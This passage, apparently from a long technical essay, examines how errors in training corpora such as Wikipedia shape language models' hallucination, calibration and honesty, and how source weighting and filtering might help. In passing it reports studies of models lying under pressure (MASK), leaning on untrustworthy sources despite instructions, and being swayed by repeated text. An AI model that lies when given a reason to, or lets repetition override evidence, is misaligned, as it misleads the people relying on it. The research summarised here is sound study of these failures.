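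A curator who searches Wikipedia for contradictions will therefore mostly find errors whose correct version is already in the training data. Those errors are still worth correcting, especially where the wrong version is more common. Finding errors that have no correct version in the data requires comparing Wikipedia with outside sources that didn't copy from it, which takes much more work per article. That work is probably most useful for claims that appear in only one article or trace back to a single source.

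## From source errors to model calibration and honesty

Training text affects both what a model answers and how confident it is. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, so its confidence becomes calibrated to the corpus, and to the world only where the corpus is right.

A model can also be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on the subjects that its sources cover badly. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the statements in a corpus belong to topics where 2% of statements are false, and the other 20% belong to topics where 12% are false. The overall error rate is

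0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

A model that repeats sources that are 96% accurate, and is 96% confident in every answer, will look well calibrated in an overall test. But it is right 98% of the time on the better topics and only 88% of the time on the worse ones, where it is 8 points too confident. If half of users' questions concern the worse topics, only 93% of its answers will be right, and it will be 3 points too confident overall.

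If the test's answer key comes from the same corpus, the model scores 100% and looks slightly underconfident. A tester would need an independent key and separate results for each topic to find the 8-point gap.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Even if every false statement in the corpus were corrected, a model trained on it would still make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this under certain assumptions, using "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood.

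Their proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort this pile if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

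The error rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will misclassify many of them, so it must also generate false birthdays unless δ is large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns only one total at one threshold, and a model could satisfy it and still be 8 points too confident on its worst topics.

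The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains errors, to produce higher error rates.

#### Facts that appear once

A model can't work out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from a pattern. For these facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts stated exactly once divided by the number of training statements. Suppose a corpus has 100 statements about birthdays. Eighty repeat the birthdays of eight famous people ten times each, and the other 20 are each about a different person, so the singleton rate is 20%.

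Facts that appear once matter mainly because they indicate how many facts are missing. Alan Turing devised the method for estimating this. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about 20%. A model can only guess the birthdays of people it has never read about, and it will nearly always be wrong.

With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

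error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training statements. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the model's error rate is at least

20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%

With only a million statements, the third term grows to 11.8% and the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound is close to the best possible.

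Another illustrative calculation shows what cleaning the corpus can and can't do. Suppose a model has never seen 20% of the facts that people ask about and gets all of those wrong, and that 3% of the facts it did learn are false. Its error rate is

20% + 0.8 × 3% = 22.4%

Halving the errors in the corpus reduces this error rate only to 21.2%. For famous people, where the model has seen every fact, the same cleaning cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.5%. Clean data is therefore not enough on its own, and it helps most where coverage is already good. Cleaning can even make coverage worse, because if a fact appears on only two pages and one is deleted, the model sees it only once.

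#### Objections and later tests

Many encyclopedic facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone who won a chess title in 1950 was probably born between 1900 and 1935, so a model can make a good guess at the decade. The bound for arbitrary facts doesn't apply directly to such questions.

A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because the program would be miscalibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a university news article from November 2026, Vempala makes a broader claim than the 2025 proof supports, calling hallucinations inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited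 dataset.

*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming calibration. It assumes that true statements are rare among the plausible ones missing from the training data, and that the data gives little hint of which they are. Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on such unseen statements, and one in 1,000 of them is true. Then, with 95% probability, its hallucination rate is at least

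10% × (1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.05) = 9.8%

so almost everything new that it produces is false.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the theory. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as agreeing with the theory.

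They agree on the direction, but the numbers are less useful for prediction. Miscalibration rose with the share of one-off facts, and the strength of both effects varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns chose not to estimate a general formula. The test also wasn't fully independent. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai and Vempala. A curator could count one-off facts to find the subjects where a model is likely to invent things, but not to predict how often it will.

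Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of eight configurations. Repetition worsened the models' calibration by making them overconfident about facts they had seen, so they produced fewer new statements and therefore fewer falsehoods.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model to answer questions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that a grader prefers. According to Kalai and colleagues, this training reduces some errors learned from the pretraining text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also damage calibration. They reprint OpenAI's charts for its 2023 model GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely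 afterward.

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the guessing that remains. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

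They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

from answering, so it does better to decline. One that is 95% sure can expect 0.5 points and should answer. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A version of this argument has since appeared in *Nature*, and Georgia Tech reports that the researchers now call such published scoring rules "open rubrics".

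Open rubrics would discourage guesses, but they wouldn't correct a falsehood the model has learned well. A model that is 95% sure the duchy of Châtellerault dates from 1492 would still give that date. Later training can correct famous myths more easily than obscure dates, because graders recognize the myths but may check a date against Wikipedia and reward the model for repeating Wikipedia's error.

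### What models write from memory

If missing facts cause many hallucinations, a model should do worst on obscure subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) gathered a lot of evidence by having three models write encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to until it had about a million.

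Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, split a sample of the articles into atomic facts, up to ten per article, and compared them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly sampled subjects. On those, it supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%.

| Links from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled |
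|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, while each of the others covers 200 subjects. As GPT-5-mini moved away from its starting point, Wikipedia supported fewer of its claims but contradicted barely more of them.

The data don't justify Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model knows more than outside evidence can confirm and so has a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem. An unsettled claim may be a true detail that Wikipedia omits or one that the model invented, and *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their later paper on the project's website, acknowledges that the evidence can't distinguish the two. About 1.7% of all claims would be false if the unsettled claims were false as rarely as the settled ones, and 31.7% if every unsettled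 claim were false. The evidence is scarcest on obscure subjects, where the theory predicts the most invention, so the steady rate of contradictions doesn't count against the theory.

Even the 1.2% is uncertain. A person checked 99 of GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts, 33 from each category, and found only 24 contradicted claims where GPT-4.1-nano had marked 33. In a separate trial of the same writing setup on 500 articles, Wikipedia contradicted 4.5% of the claims.

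These figures also can't measure how many of Wikipedia's own errors a model repeats, because a claim that copies a Wikipedia error counts as supported. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims about some subjects against 133 selected websites, excluding Wikipedia and its copies. On subjects missing from Wikipedia, those sites supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. A similar check on subjects that Wikipedia does cover could detect repeated errors if the other sites hadn't taken their facts from Wikipedia.

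In the trial, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write a fact sheet before each article, limited to facts it rated at least 75% likely. The share of unsettled claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. Planning the article may explain part of that improvement, but the result suggests that models can sometimes identify the details they are least sure of.

### Marks of doubt

A model could be less confident about poorly sourced statements if its training text identified them. Wikipedia often does this with "citation needed" tags, "disputed" banners, footnotes and talk pages, but preparing the text for pretraining can remove all of these.

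Keeping the tags would expose only a small share of the errors. In Magnus's 2007 test, editors had tagged only 14% of the planted claims that were still in place after 48 hours. Most tags indicate a missing source, so a model that learned to assign lower confidence to tagged sentences would do the same to many true ones.

The position of a tag affects what a model can learn from it. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag that follows "1492" can't affect the loss on "1492". The model learns to make the date just as probable as it would without the tag, and separately learns that a tag often follows such sentences. A banner at the top of an article comes before all the text it applies to, so a model could learn to treat that text differently. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models learned less from statements that opened with a tag marking them as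 unreliable, though the effect was small. A curator who wants tags to influence the model's confidence should probably move each one in front of its sentence.

Models respond to expressions of doubt in a prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", and phrased each in 19 ways. They gave these to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, then asked whether the corresponding true statement was correct and whether the false one was. They counted a model as accepting the falsehood only if it answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

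Weak wording, such as "might be", and reports of what somebody else believes persuaded the models less often than most other phrasings. Appeals to authority and a formal tone persuaded them more often. Larger models and those with later training were harder to persuade.

So models can distinguish a hedged claim from a confident one, which they would need to do to benefit from Wikipedia's tags. But a hedge in a prompt is present when the model answers, whereas a tag in the training text would have to affect answers the model gives months later, without the tag in the prompt. A direct test would be to train two models on the same articles, one with the tags and one without, and compare their calibration on the tagged statements, using sources independent of Wikipedia. The test should also include untagged statements, because the model trained with tags might learn to treat any untagged sentence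 as true.

### Honest and wrong

A model that has learned a wrong date from an encyclopedia, and repeats it with no more confidence than it actually has, is honest but wrong. Many benchmarks can't distinguish this kind of error from a lie. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. TruthfulQA scores only whether an answer is true, so a model that has absorbed a myth gets the same mark as one that knows better and repeats the myth anyway.

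MASK, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, scores honesty and accuracy separately. A model first answers neutral questions, which establish what it takes to be true. It is then put in a situation with a reason to lie, such as speaking for a company with something to hide. Accuracy depends on whether the neutral answer is true, and honesty depends on whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. In the original results, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

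This method only works if the neutral answer reveals a stable belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the prompt agreed on Palis.

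A model that changes its answer to match a unanimous group may be treating the group's agreement as evidence, so the new answer isn't necessarily a lie. A fair honesty test has to give the model an incentive to lie without also giving it evidence that its original answer was wrong.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which answers would hold up. For each question they wrote about eight related ones, and computed

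score = (share of right answers to the question) × (geometric mean of the shares for the related questions)

They then compared the questions with the highest and lowest scores, all of which Qwen3 had answered correctly every time. When other speakers disagreed or brought up a misleading subject, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of questions and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. Three other models showed similar differences. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a model recalls a fact more reliably under such pressure when it has also learned related facts. A correction made in one sentence of a corpus may therefore be less likely to hold up than one that appears throughout the related articles.

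### How models judge sources in a prompt

Chatbots often answer from web pages that a search has placed in the prompt, so their answers also depend on how well they judge sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of sites such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a fan fiction archive, and each had a matching web address. The prompts included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often four models failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction.

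| Task and failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fan fiction has the answer; the model uses it | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Wikipedia and fan fiction disagree; the model doesn't give Wikipedia's answer | 26.3% | 16.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| The model summarizes both; the summary includes the fan fiction's claim | 41.8% | 24.7% | 38.7% | 52.5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, which reason step by step before answering, nearly always chose Wikipedia's number when it conflicted with one from fan fiction. But when fan fiction was the only source, they almost never declined to answer.

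The models could identify the better sources when asked, but had difficulty acting on that judgment. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, but the summary it then wrote included the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

The main test was harsh in counting "I don't know" as a failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added a conflicting detail to each pair. Gemini failed on 24% of the pairs it was given and answered "I don't know" to 22%. If those answers were counted as failures here too, it gave a wrong answer only about 2% of the time. Kalai and colleagues want graders to reward this kind of restraint. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

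Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, examined what happens when a less credible source repeats itself. They gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organization. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. Each model saw 7,440 such conflicts, with the tables in both orders.

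Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for institutional sources. When Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from social media, all 13 models switched to the social media version. Their preference moved by 34 percentage points on average when the two tables came from different users, and by 30 points when both came from the same user, even though the second table then added no evidence. When a single table named both users as its source, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred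 the government table. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people who supported it.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by 78% to 79%, even for types of source that weren't in that training.

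The models in the experiment had to choose between two answers without reasoning step by step. Adding a "can't be answered" option made less difference than one might expect, because most of the models rarely chose it. Reasoning models might resist repetition better, since they were better at resolving contradictions in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test.

The result suggests a risk for systems that search the web, where several sites may copy one Wikipedia error in the same words. A model could then favor the copied error over the correct date on a page it considers the best source. Merging pages that agree into a single entry listing all their addresses should reduce this risk, since the models were far less affected when one table named both users.

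## Giving reliable text more weight

A model learns whatever its training text repeats, true or false. A developer could use this by repeating the more reliable sources during pretraining, most simply by raising Wikipedia's mixture weight. Whether this makes the model's answers more truthful depends on what the rest of the corpus contains about the same facts.

### What extra passes do to one fact

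Suppose Wikipedia states a fact correctly once. Elsewhere in the corpus, three passages also have it right, and six give the same wrong answer. A model that matches frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If the developer makes *w* passes over Wikipedia and one over everything else, that probability becomes

(*w* + 3) ÷ (*w* + 9)

Three passes raise the model's confidence in the right answer to 50%. A fourth raises it to 54%, which is enough if the software always picks the most probable answer. But reaching 90% takes 51 passes.

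The same weight does harm when Wikipedia is wrong. The last column below reverses the example, so that Wikipedia and three other passages have the wrong answer and six have the right one.

| Passes over Wikipedia | Probability of the right answer if Wikipedia is right | Probability of the right answer if Wikipedia is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 54% | 46% |
| 15 | 75% | 25% |
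| 51 | 90% | 10% |

The number of passes needed also depends on how much other text covers the fact. With *r* right and *e* wrong passages elsewhere, giving the right answer a share *s* takes

*w* = *s* × *e* ÷ (1 − *s*) − *r*

passes. For a popular myth with 30 right passages and 60 wrong ones, an even split takes 30 passes, and 90% takes 510. If the only other passage is a single wrong one, one pass gives an even split and nine give 90%. Extra passes can therefore settle obscure facts, but they hardly affect a widely repeated myth.

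Giving Wikipedia enough weight to override the majority of other web pages improves accuracy only if Wikipedia is more accurate than that majority, not just more accurate than the average page. Suppose Wikipedia is wrong about 3% of facts, the majority answer is wrong about 10%, and their errors are independent. Overriding the majority then corrects 9.7% of the facts and introduces errors in 2.7%. But if the majority answer is wrong about only 2%, overriding it corrects 1.9% and introduces errors in 2.9%. A majority can be that accurate even when the individual pages are much less accurate. If a question has two possible answers and nine independent pages are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time.

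These calculations are for the case where the wrong passages all give the same answer. When their answers differ, as the random errors did in Krestnikov's experiments, the right answer needs less extra weight, or none.

### How much each source should count

Research on combining conflicting sources offers a more principled way to set the weights. If a question has two possible answers and the sources make their mistakes independently, each source adds

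ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

to the total for the answer it gives, where *p* is the source's accuracy. The answer with the larger total is more likely to be right, provided that both seemed equally likely at the start.

A source that is right 97% of the time gets a weight of 3.48, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. The better source therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones (2.77 combined) but not three (4.16). Its answer has a 67% chance of being right when two weaker sources disagree with it and a 34% chance when three do.

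If the three weaker sources copied from one another, they count as one source. Their total falls back to 1.39, and the better source's answer has an 89% chance of being right. A model that matches frequencies would count all three copies, so the pages that repeat Wikipedia already give it extra weight in most corpora.

Many questions have more than two possible answers. If there are *n* equally likely wrong ones, each source counts for ln(*n* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). With ten wrong answers, the 97% source counts for 5.78 and each 80% source for 3.69, so two 80% sources that agree now outweigh it with a combined 7.38. When many wrong answers are possible, two sources seldom give the same one by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence unless one copied the other.

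When a question has two possible answers, the 97% source counts for about two and a half times as much as an 80% source. A developer could imitate this by making two and a half passes over Wikipedia for every pass over the other pages. The model would then give the higher probability to the same answer as the rule, but its confidence would be wrong. To match the probabilities above, Wikipedia would need eight passes when one page disagrees with it, four when two do, and one and a half when three do, so no single mixture weight gives the right confidence in all these cases.

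The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise for fine adjustments. An estimated 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts are inconsistent, with a 99% interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. If those were error rates, Wikipedia would count for as much as 2.1 to 3.0 pages that are 80% accurate. At either end of the interval, it would outweigh two such pages but not three. That is precise enough for a rough decision, but not for choosing between, say, 2.2 and 2.8 passes. The accuracy of the other pages is even less certain. If Wikipedia's error rate were 3%, it would count for 4.1 pages if they were right 70% of the time, but only 1.6 if they were right 90% of the time.

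### Google's attempt to measure accuracy across the web

Researchers at Google tried to estimate *p* for the whole web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, judged web pages by whether their facts were correct instead of by how many other pages linked to them. The basic method has five steps:

1. Use 16 extraction programs to turn web pages into simple statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
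2. Give every source a starting accuracy, such as 80%.
3. Work out how probable each value is, using the sources that give it and their accuracies.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Scoring sources higher for stating probable facts is circular, because a fact counts as more probable when high-scoring sources state it. The method can still work if most facts appear on many pages and most of those pages are right about them.

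The extraction programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. The paper illustrates the problem with eight invented pages: four give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and return each answer 12 times, so a simple count ends in a tie. The full model avoids the tie by also estimating each program's reliability, which lets it identify many of the "Kenya" results as misreadings.

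Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. About 119 million of the pages, or 6%, had the five reliably extracted statements needed for a score. They then checked 100 random websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 had problems such as trivial statements, off-topic statements, or extraction errors, and the paper lists none that failed because its facts were false.

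Accuracy had little to do with popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance, above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

The method would be least dependable for judging Wikipedia itself. Dong and colleagues tested its results against Freebase, a database that had imported many of its facts from Wikipedia, so an error shared by both would have counted as correct. They also had no way to detect copying among billions of pages, so a false claim that many sites had copied could raise all their scores.

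*CrediBench* (2025), a project with a similar aim, predicts the credibility of websites from their text, the links between them and how both change over time. Combining these kinds of evidence raised its classifier's accuracy from 56% to 85% on websites in four categories: misinformation, crowdsourced content, malware and phishing. To set weights, a curator would need to estimate whether an encyclopedia is wrong about 1% or 3% of its facts, which is much harder than separating phishing sites from ordinary ones.

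### What the mixture experiments measured

Developers set mixture weights by training models on different mixtures and comparing losses or test scores, not by using such estimates. These experiments give little support to the idea that more Wikipedia is always better.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a public corpus, and each time pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on what remained. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets. The table shows how the scores changed relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

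| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change, all questions | Change, questions based on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −3.2 |

Even on questions based on Wikipedia, removing books or general web pages did more harm than removing Wikipedia, partly because Wikipedia was such a small part of the corpus. Removing it lowered performance by about 0.14 points for each percent of the corpus removed, compared with 0.18 for Common Crawl and 0.39 for books. The results are also noisy. Removing social media text raised the average by 0.4 points, so a drop of 0.3 can't be distinguished from no effect.

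*DataComp-LM* (2024) tested the effect of adding curated sources to web text. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters either on web pages alone or on a mixture that took one third of its text from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They scored each model by its average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets zero.

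| Web text | Alone | With one third curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The curated sources improved the three weaker collections but made the best-filtered one worse. Wikipedia's value evidently depends on the text it replaces, though this experiment can't separate its effect from that of code or books.

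Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, had an algorithm choose the weights. They first trained a small reference model, then a second small model whose training increased the weight of any source on which it was furthest behind the reference:

excess loss = loss of the second model − loss of the reference model

A source gets more weight if its text is learnable and the second model hasn't learned it yet. Xie and colleagues averaged the weights over the run and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. General web pages rose from 11% of the mixture to 61%, while Wikipedia fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The large model still became better at predicting text from all 22 sources, including Wikipedia, and its average accuracy on five test sets rose by 6.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that what a model learns from varied text carries over to other sources.

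The algorithm does not measure whether text is true. A false story repeated consistently across many pages is easy to learn, so it could get as much weight as a true one. The weights are also unstable. A larger helper model favored a different web collection. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply during training, and that small trials can be misleading about which sources matter at full scale.

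One cause of misleading trials is repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed general web pages with WikiText, a collection of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's good and featured articles. In a run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture for their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, had 15% WikiText. That is

0.15 × 3.74 billion ÷ 0.117 billion = 4.8 passes

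In a trial with one sixteenth as many tokens, the predicted best mixture was 100% WikiText, because the model would go through the collection only twice. When the researchers also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the predicted WikiText share was within 10 percentage points of the best one.

Zhou and colleagues judged each mixture only by how well the model predicted other good and featured Wikipedia articles. This test should favor Wikipedia as much as any could, yet the best mixture was still mostly ordinary web pages.

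Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind *Olmo 3*'s mixture and add a limit on repetition:

mixture weight ≤ *k* × tokens in the source ÷ total training tokens

where *k* is the largest number of passes allowed. Changing *k* changed the whole mixture. As they relaxed the limit, the best weight for web pages about software development rose and the weight for literature fell. So a source can get a large weight because better text has run out. Their target was the model's ability to predict correct answers in 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and question answering.

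All of these experiments compared mixtures by loss or benchmark scores, and none reported a separate measure of truthfulness or calibration. Question-answering scores come closest, but many of the answer keys come from Wikipedia and share its errors.

### Selecting text for correctness

No published pretraining run appears to have weighted its sources by their measured rates of factual error. A few projects have instead used a language model's rating of each document's correctness.

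In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) paid about $13,900 to have GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents on 14 criteria, including accuracy. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings, used it to rate 447 billion tokens of text, and selected 30 billion of those tokens to train a new model. A model trained on the documents with the top overall score outperformed one trained on a random sample, even when the random sample was 50% larger. But the overall score combines accuracy with qualities such as originality and consistent style, so the result doesn't show what accuracy contributed.

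*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) has a label for "technical correctness". Its mathematics collection includes only documents that have one of the two highest ratings and also meet conditions on subject, format and depth of reasoning. Of 23.6 billion documents, 19.8 million pass. As with *DataMan*, the effect of correctness can't be separated from that of the other criteria.

Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues tested such labels one at a time in *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) by training models on 42.8 billion tokens of filtered web text. Models trained on documents labeled "highly correct" were generally better at predicting the right answers to reasoning, coding and knowledge tests than models trained on unfiltered text. So were models trained on documents whose content doesn't go out of date, documents with more educational content, or documents that apply knowledge to a task. The researchers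 built their combined filters from the five strongest labels, which didn't include correctness.

All three projects judge correctness from the document alone. This can catch a faulty proof or a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but a wrong date in a well-written biography looks like a right one. The label therefore can't replace a measured error rate.

One experiment on selected text did include TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, and it scored 35.2 on TruthfulQA. The score was 37.8 when a quality filter selected the best 70% of a larger pool for training, and also 37.8 when the model trained on 240 billion tokens without the filter. With 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of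 about 3.3 points, so neither gain is convincing. The filter also wasn't designed to select for truth.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests that accurate training text may not be enough to make a model's output accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways to remove doubtful claims from fine-tuning text. One kept only claims that reference documents supported. The other filtered claims using the model's internal signs of belief, which left in more unsupported claims. Yet the second version led to more factual output, as judged by the same reference documents. One possible explanation is that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned encourages it to guess. Models learn most of their facts during pretraining, so the result may not carry over. But it is a good reason to measure the accuracy of a model's output after training instead of assuming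 that it will match the accuracy of the training text.

### What repetition costs

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same dataset up to about four times works nearly as well as training on new text, but further passes help less. Results from Zhou's group suggest that the useful number of passes depends on the model's size. The best number of passes over WikiText was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 5 for the two largest models. Larger models learn more from each pass, so additional passes help them less.

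This makes the 51 passes in the first example look even less realistic, because that calculation treats every pass as equal to a new passage. If each pass after the fourth had only half the effect, reaching 90% would take 98 passes.

A moderate increase is cheap, however. *Olmo 3*'s developers had 3.69 billion tokens of encyclopedic text and a training run of 5.9 trillion. Four passes would make up

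4 × 3.69 billion ÷ 5,900 billion = 0.25%

of the run, about six times the share they used. The additional passes would displace only about 0.2% of the other text. Fifty-one passes would take up 3.2% of the run.

Repetition studies measure how well a model predicts text, and the best number of passes for truthfulness could be different. A developer might accept slightly higher loss on other text in return for fewer wrong answers. The largest model that Zhou and colleagues trained is also tiny by current standards, so four or five passes is only a sensible starting point for testing.

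### What narrow filters discard

A developer can also favor Wikipedia indirectly, by keeping the web pages that resemble it. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to accept articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't match the factual reliability of news sources. A filter like this can make a corpus more uniform and less representative of how people write, without making it more accurate.

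Filtering can also remove much of the text on some subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites gave low scores to medical papers, academic writing and code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with a standard set of simple rules for cleaning web text. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the model's collections of web pages about science, code and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion in all.

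Light filtering can still help. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9% of a web corpus that their classifier rated lowest, scores rose by 2.5% on average and by about 6% on medical and academic questions, even though the classifier rates medical and academic writing poorly. Removing 54% reduced the average gain to 0.7% and lowered scores on questions about books by 6.7%. Results also depend on which text the filter uses as its example of good writing. In *DataComp-LM*, a filter that used Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, while one that used instructions and plain-language explanations led to 41.0.

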